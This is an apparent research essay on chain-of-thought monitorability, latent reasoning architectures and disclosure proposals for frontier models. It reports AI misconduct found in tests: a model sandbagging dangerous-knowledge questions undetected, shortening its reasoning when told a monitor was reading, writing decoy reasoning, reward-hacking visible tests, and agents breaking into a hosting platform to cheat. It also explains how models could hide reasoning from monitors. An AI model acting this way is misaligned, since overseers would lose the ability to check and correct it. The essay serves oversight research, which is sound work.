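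Replacing all the latent states with random vectors of the same size changed 13.9% of Coconut's answers at epoch 6 and none at epoch 48. Swapping the states between the original and edited puzzles changed only 2 of 2,430 answers across epochs 15, 16 and 48. At epoch 15 the model still followed most edits, so it was probably relying on the remaining written steps. The fall in CFR therefore seems to reflect the loss of those written steps, and is weak evidence that the model ever reasoned in the latent steps.

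Reliance on latent states can also grow during training. Jin and colleagues trained Coconut on two versions of the GSM8K word problems, one requiring the model to produce a number and the other giving it two numbers to choose from. When the model had to produce a number, disrupting its latent states with random vectors changed 64% of its answers early in training and 87% at the end. When it had two options, the figure fell from 32% to 10%. Coconut was more accurate than written steps with the options (86.8% against 82.8%) and less accurate without them (35.6% against 44.6%), so it did best where its answers depended least on its latent states. The two versions used separately trained models, and the test doesn't show what the latent states mean, but rising accuracy is not a reliable sign that a checkpoint is still in use.

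The copies showed when responsiveness disappeared, so Jin and colleagues knew where to intervene. In one version, they trained each latent state to predict the first token of the category that the removed step had reached. CFR at the end of training was 30%, compared with 10% for a matching run without this target. In another version, they also mixed in examples from earlier stages, where some steps were still in words. Accuracy was 96%, compared with 90% for the matching run, and CFR was 28%. When they let this version write its later steps as text, CFR rose to 56% and accuracy fell to 88%. These gains are worthwhile for a small model on one task, but it still falls well short of the model that writes everything out.

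### Why a better model needs the checkpoint less often

A checkpoint can keep its meaning and still reveal less of a model's reasoning, because a better model does more reasoning between checkpoints. Pachocki and colleagues tracked this at OpenAI through two proxies for monitorability: no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do when it must answer without writing any reasoning, and CoT controllability, which is how well it can change its written reasoning when told to.

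Research has found that base models with lower perplexity, meaning those that predict text better, reason better without a chain of thought, as do models with some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability, a model's ability to modify its reasoning when instructed. In tests on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. OpenAI is concerned that a model able to change its reasoning when observed could look safer in tests than it is.

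Pachocki and colleagues call both proxies imperfect. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its steps, and one that can alter its reasoning may never do so unprompted. Inc. Russia reports that, in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor. For checkpoints in latent reasoning, no-CoT capability seems the more useful proxy because it concerns how much reasoning can happen between readable points, whatever form those points take.

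Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

$$\log \text{perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to the actual token $x_t$ after reading the tokens before it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, these correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

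Models will probably do more silent reasoning as they get better at predicting text. Suppose a training text says "Ana bought four pens at £3 each, paid with a £20 note and got £8 back." The text never mentions £12, so a model that predicts the "8" by calculation has to multiply and subtract in one pass. Training a model to predict such sentences better therefore rewards arithmetic that isn't written down.

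*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) finds a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the model built from it can do without a chain of thought. It also argues that architectural changes can raise that ability further. The correlation doesn't establish the cause, since newer models differ from older ones in many other ways. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator thezvi observes that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and have improved sharply since. Most of the early experience of monitoring reasoning models therefore comes from a period when pretraining added little to what they could do without a chain of thought, which is a reason to worry that written reasoning will become less informative.

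Suppose a task has 60 dependent steps and a word bottleneck follows every forward pass. A model that can do two steps per pass needs 30 passes and must put 29 intermediate results into words. A better model that can do 20 steps per pass writes only two intermediate results, and one that can do all 60 writes none. The bottleneck would be as complete and legible as before, but it would show far less of the reasoning. Measuring opaque serial depth wouldn't reveal the change, because it measures the depth the architecture permits, and a better model may just use more of it.

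Checkpoints inside a latent reasoning model have the same problem. If a model works out Ana's £8 while reading the question, a checkpoint between the multiplication and the subtraction may show a 12 that no later step depends on. Cywinski and colleagues found that CODI, with only a billion parameters, already computes some of its intermediate results and answers while reading the question.

People also give better models longer tasks, which may still take many passes, so checkpoints are unlikely to become empty. They will probably keep showing the outline of a long task but stop showing shorter pieces of reasoning. A decision about whether to follow an instruction may take only a few steps, so it could disappear from checkpoints early.

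Developers could respond by using a weaker model that has to write more. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) finds that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. Inc. Russia reports that in OpenAI's earlier research, a fairly small model with a long chain could sometimes match a stronger model with a short one, but it used more computing power. A company that answers millions of requests would have a strong incentive to choose the short chain.

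### Rewarding text for being informative

Anwar and colleagues try to counter the loss by training for monitorability directly. They reward reasoning text $Z$ for how much it reveals about the output $O$ beyond what the prompt $X$ already reveals. The measure is conditional mutual information, $I(O; Z \mid X)$. To estimate it, they have the model answer each prompt several times and reward run $i$ by

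$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right]$$

where $z_i$ and $o_i$ are the reasoning and output of that run, $|o_i|$ is the output's length in tokens, $n$ is the number of runs and $\pi$ is the model's own probability. The second term shows how likely the same output would be after the reasoning from a typical run.

For example, one run of the pen problem multiplies 3 by 4 and answers 8, while another adds them by mistake and answers 13. If the model gives "8" a probability of 0.9 after the first run's reasoning and 0.1 after the second's, the average is 0.5, and the first run's reward is $\ln(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.59$. If both runs wrote only "let me work this out", the probability of "8" might be 0.5 after either, and the reward would be zero.

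A model could also earn this reward with a private code, such as writing "hmm" whenever it is about to answer 8. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalise the model when a given piece of reasoning leads to different outputs than it did before this training. They apply the reward only to the reasoning tokens and the penalty only to the output tokens. They also cap the reward for the most informative quarter of runs, so training concentrates on the rest. The method uses no labels and no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy any particular reader.

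On the model with shortened reasoning, the method recovered 56% of the lost score on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 80% of the token savings. It recovered 42% on a broad knowledge test and 24% on the AIME. The original losses were small, so the 56% recovery amounts to less than 0.2 points on the four-point scale.

The gains were larger for models whose reasoning had stopped revealing misconduct. One of these wrote code that passed the tests it could see but failed hidden ones. A monitor caught 1.4% of its cheating before the training and 37.4% afterwards, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty, the monitor caught 54.5%, but false alarms reached 20.1%. The share of solutions that really worked rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, mostly because the model produced different reasoning that led to correct code.

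The method also helped models with no induced fault. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one monitor's balanced accuracy in predicting unsafe responses rose from 60.5% to 70.2% (chance is 50%). A linear probe on hidden states taken throughout the reasoning improved from 71.4% to 80.2%, so training the text also made safety-relevant information easier to find in the model's internal states.

Applying the reward directly to latent states would be harder. Coconut computes its continuous thoughts from the question without any random choice, so every run on a given question produces the same thoughts and the reward is always zero. Designers would first have to make the thoughts vary, for example by adding noise. The reward could then help reduce idle states, since a state that never affects the output gets no reward.

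It would not make those states readable. The model could earn the full reward by encoding the output in its vectors in a form that only it can use. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) showed in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because the monitor must also be able to extract the information. The penalty helps with written reasoning because it preserves a mapping from text to output that starts out fairly readable, whereas the mapping it would preserve in Coconut is unreadable from the start.

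Discrete Latent Reasoning looks like a better candidate. Its codes come from written solutions, a decoder translates them into text, and the model can sample different codes for the same question. Its main fault is that the answer hardly depends on the codes, and the reward would correct this. Designers would also have to freeze the decoder, because the penalty keeps stable how codes lead to outputs but not how the decoder translates them. Repeating the deletion and swap tests after such training would show whether it had worked.

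Another option is to reward what a chosen reader can infer from the state. *Learning to Be Monitored* does this for written reasoning. The model earns 4 points when a monitor correctly detects the target behaviour, loses 2 when the monitor misses it or raises a false alarm, and earns nothing when the monitor correctly flags nothing. This reward targets readability more directly, but it gives the model more points for misbehaving visibly than for behaving well. Anwar and colleagues also cite earlier work in which rewarding a monitor's accuracy produced only limited and inconsistent gains.

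Mutual information has another limit that matters more as models improve. If every run of the pen problem ends in the same output with near certainty, both terms of the reward are close to zero, whatever the reasoning contains. The method can make a model's text more informative where its outputs vary, but it doesn't reward the model for showing its steps on problems it already solves reliably without writing them down.

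## Should developers rely on such checkpoints, and what should they disclose?

A public dispute over the loss of readable reasoning began on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had built the model with recurrent depth, another name for looped layers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that this, if true, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

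### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

The claim about looped layers rests on one anonymous source. Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny it, and that OpenAI pointed to Pachocki's statement when asked for more detail. The depth figure comes from OpenAI, which, as Baert objected, didn't specify whether it covers one token or a whole response.

The loss of monitorability is much better established, because OpenAI measured it. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors reading only the chain of thought do worse on Astra than on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap comes from Astra writing shorter chains, some of them empty, and the gap narrows when Astra writes more. The exceptions are two tests in which a change to the prompt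 shifted Astra's answers, but even its long chains gave a rationale that looked independent of the change.

OpenAI also tested what Astra could hide if it tried:

- **Failing on purpose.** Researchers told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge without getting caught. A monitor that searched its reasoning for signs of this caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.
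- **Attacking a planted target.** Researchers told Astra to break into a decoy system. When they added only that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less, and some successful attacks contained no reasoning at all. A monitor that also saw its actions caught every attack.
- **Solving a secret maths problem.** Astra had to solve a problem that needs at least 1,000 tokens of working and hide the answer in some code. It solved some of these, but a monitor that saw everything always noticed.

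Astra can therefore leave out short reasoning but apparently still has to write out long reasoning where a monitor can see it. When the reasoning is missing, a monitor can still use the model's actions to detect visible harm, such as an attack. But a deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake, so actions reveal little. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which reads both reasoning and actions, caught almost none of the deliberate errors on the dangerous-knowledge questions. An ordinary word bottleneck thus failed where overseers had little other evidence, which is a good reason not to base a safety argument on a readable checkpoint alone.

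The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, separately measured how difficult a maths problem Astra could solve half the time without writing any reasoning. It expressed difficulty as a length of time. The figure was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that Astra's figure may be too high if its training data contained the problems.

None of this shows that looping caused the decline. Tomek Korbak, who worked at OpenAI at the time, attributed it to a jump in intelligence, not the architecture. Pachocki and colleagues later found that better pretraining and some architectural changes both help models reason without writing. Separating the two effects in Astra would require comparing it with a copy trained without the loops.

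### Keeping the reasoning in text

Many safety researchers want developers to keep reasoning in text and avoid architectures that allow long latent reasoning. They argue that nothing is ready to replace text reasoning.

AISI had already argued much of this four months before Astra's release. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities, and concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will take over. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says that if it does, one of the strongest current sources of oversight will disappear. Some companies have started using simple probes on internal states in their products, but the more advanced tools aren't mature enough to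 make up for the loss.

The institute is also concerned about memory. AI systems now store memories and send each other messages in text, but future systems might store memories as vectors or keep updating their weights between sessions. In a summary of the report, Taylor recommends that developers preserve text-based reasoning and memory where possible, and keep logs detailed enough to reconstruct an incident. Memory deserves at least as much attention as looping, because a vector memory puts no limit on depth.

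Readable reasoning has already helped in an investigation. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI hosting platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Greenblatt, who helped investigate, says the team relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought and that latent reasoning would have greatly undermined the work. In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) make the related legal argument that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

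Another worry is that a small step makes larger ones easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wasn't too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but thought a slide towards many loops would be very bad. Hashim reports that some researchers object to any step that might weaken monitorability and want a norm against ever trading it for performance. A norm with no exceptions is easier to defend than a threshold that each company can interpret for itself.

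Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected that readable reasoning was always too fragile to serve as a long-term basis for safety, and that the field shouldn't coordinate around it. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early when nobody has a replacement. Shavit seems right about what to do now, but Achiam's point is still a reason to reject any plan that would leave developers with no other safeguard once the text stops being informative.

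Developers can't keep all of a model's reasoning in text, because every forward pass does computation that nobody reads. So anyone who wants to rule out deep latent architectures has to specify a maximum depth.

### Allowing more depth within a measured limit

Astral Codex Ten defends a more permissive position, arguing that the danger comes from a model's total depth, however the developer reaches it. Suppose a harmful plan takes 1,000 consecutive layers of processing. A model with 100 layers has to write down intermediate results, which gives a monitor a chance to catch the plan. A model that loops those 100 layers ten times could finish the plan unseen, but so could a model built with 1,000 separate layers. GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, and nobody treated that increase as a threat to oversight.

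Sheffield and colleagues estimated that ordinary scaling raises depth by about 22% a year. Astra came out about three and a half years after GPT-4, enough time for depth to roughly double at that rate ($1.22^{3.5} \approx 2$). If Pachocki's figure is right and counts depth in a comparable way, Astra is no deeper than ordinary scaling would predict. This is only a rough check, because the estimate comes from open models.

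Astral Codex Ten also gives reasons why companies won't loop without limit. Each extra loop uses computing power that could go to writing more reasoning. Repeating a layer also doesn't add room for more knowledge, as a new layer would. And nobody yet knows how to train a general model to reason in vectors for as long as it can in text, because models learn to reason largely from human writing. The article puts the gain from doubling the layers by looping at 0.03 of a model generation, compared with about 0.25 for doubling the real layers, but these numbers came from asking an AI model and are little more than a guess.

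These obstacles might not last. *Full-bandwidth transformer* and *Attention Latent Feedback* already get modest gains from feeding vectors back along the text, and the second does so with little overhead. A company that relied on the difficulty of training to keep its models shallow would lose that protection once someone solved the problem.

Baert's argument about shared caches shows that the comparison between looping and adding layers is convincing only if each loop has its own cache. An outsider can't tell whether the loops have separate caches without knowing how the company runs the model.

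A depth limit also protects against only one kind of loss. It would prevent a sudden move to a thousand continuous thoughts, which is a good enough reason to have one, but it wouldn't have prevented the fall in monitorability that OpenAI measured. OpenAI says Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, yet AISI's measure of silent mathematics rose more than eightfold between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, though contamination may explain part of that rise.

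### Moving the reasoning into vectors on purpose

A few people tentatively argue that latent reasoning could be easier to oversee than reasoning in text. This position has little support, but it is based on a real weakness of text.

A model's written reasoning can be for show. In one of OpenAI's tests, the user asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by a window, and then it gave the right answer. Training on answers can also accidentally change the style of written reasoning. Continuous thoughts might be less affected because they look nothing like answers.

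Defenders of latent reasoning also argue that written reasoning may not remain clear English. AISI found that Astra writes in a compressed style and uses more phrases with unclear meaning than earlier models. If that trend continues, an overseer will have to piece together a thought from many cryptic tokens that depend on one another. A single vector that held the whole thought might be easier to translate.

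The evidence so far doesn't support this hope. In existing models, each continuous thought doesn't neatly hold one step of reasoning. Coconut uses two vectors for each written step, CODI's readable numbers appeared in only two of its six vectors, and Render-of-Thought's vectors were almost interchangeable between problems. Models also do part of the work while reading the question, and even a perfect translation of every vector would miss that part.

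The protection from training is also doubtful, because in Coconut and CODI the same network produces both the thoughts and the answers. A reward for the answer reinforces whatever led to it, in words or in vectors. The lack of readable text doesn't prevent deception either. An overseer would read the vectors through a translator, and natural language autoencoders can already produce false statements that help with reconstruction. If developers trained a model against such a translator, the model could learn to produce vectors that translate into something harmless.

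The best evidence for the position comes from Ferreira and colleagues, who found that a monitor with access to a small model's internals could detect the use of hints about as well in latent reasoning as in written maths. But the same probes worked on a model with no reasoning steps, so the result is mainly evidence for probes. Developers can also run probes on a model that reasons in text, which gives them both probes and readable reasoning. They could also have a separate network write the reasoning, which keeps it in words and gives it some protection from training on answers.

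### What Redwood Research asks developers to publish

Outsiders can't judge any of these positions for a particular model without facts that companies keep secret. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published nine days after the report about Astra, Redwood Research asks companies for three kinds of disclosure.

The first is regular reports on how much latent reasoning their architectures allow. Redwood suggests measuring this by opaque serial depth. A company would publish the largest depth among its models in real use and the depth of the models its staff use most. It would express these as multiples of an open model's depth, as Sheffield and colleagues also advise, and publish its method. If it used a shortcut that lowers its own figure, it would apply the same shortcut to the open model. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at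 least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including research prototypes. The warning has to come early because a company can abandon a prototype much more easily than a finished product.

Outsiders would verify the figures without needing to see the architecture. They could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false statements to them. This partly answers the objection that disclosure would leak valuable techniques to competitors, because a figure such as "1.8 times as deep as Gemma 3 27B" reveals little about how to build the model.

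Redwood acknowledges that depth can miss communication between agents. If one agent hands part of its cache to another, a lot of information can pass unread while the depth hardly changes. Companies should therefore also disclose whether their agents exchange vectors or store shared memories as vectors.

As an additional or alternative measure, Redwood proposes comparing a model's general ability with its ability when it can't write any reasoning. Suppose that, in past models, a 10-point rise in a general capability index came with a 6-point rise in the same index measured without written reasoning. If a new architecture adds 10 points to the general score but 15 to the score without written reasoning, it has shifted reasoning out of the text far more than ordinary progress would. For Astra, this comparison would probably have been more informative than depth, because it measures what a model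 does with its depth.

Redwood's second request is that companies publish what they know about how architecture and training affect monitorability, and let outside experts see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and report to the public. This would happen about every six months, and possibly also whenever a new method greatly increased depth.

Finally, each company would publish a policy on architectures. It would define which designs could greatly increase latent reasoning, what evidence would show that such a design is still monitorable, and how the company weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood also wants to know roughly what share of research computing and staff goes into such designs, so that the debate can start before a company has a product to defend.

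For models with built-in checkpoints, the proposal should also ask companies to report depth both with and without each disputed checkpoint, and to publish the tests that show whether the model uses what the checkpoint displays. Otherwise, a company whose model reasons through a trained translator could report a low depth by counting the translator's output as readable. Deciding whether to count a checkpoint as readable changes DiffusionGemma's depth about 26-fold.

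### What developers have done since

OpenAI has been fairly open about the decline in monitorability. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, listed lower monitorability among the most important facts about the release and called for ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. OpenAI has also said it won't accept further loss of monitoring beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. This is the beginning of a policy, but the limit has no number, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI is keeping to it. Other developers can at least measure the same thing, because OpenAI had already released most of its monitorability tests in April, as Guan and colleagues describe.

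Korbak and co-authors, including Pachocki, asked developers in 2025 to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Some reporting may happen through regulators. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that under the European Union's code of practice, developers file this kind of report with the EU's AI Office, but Redwood wants the information to be public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends standards for measuring monitorability and says companies should use it as a key metric when they develop and deploy models.

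Companies have moved faster on outside access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes a White House accord in which leaders of major AI companies committed to using independent external auditors. The commitment is voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over what the auditors see. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with access comparable to an employee's, although the two already do business together.

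On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Depending on the evaluation, the evaluators can see source code, training data and saved copies of models. Apollo will spend four months testing several claims, including that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to subvert its developers. This testing is close to the independent review of evidence that Redwood asked for.

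The publication terms could be a problem, especially for depth reports. Redwood's easiest way to verify a depth figure relies on conversations with employees, but Apollo can't publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to attest, so readers would at least know that something was missing. As of early December, no major developer appears to have published an externally verified depth figure or a full architecture policy of the kind Redwood describes.

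Outsiders also need to see the text that these checkpoints produce. OpenAI gives users summaries of Astra's reasoning instead of the full reasoning. When AISI ran long simulated cyberattacks through the user API, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. AISI had intended to use such summaries for monitoring in its cyber evaluations.
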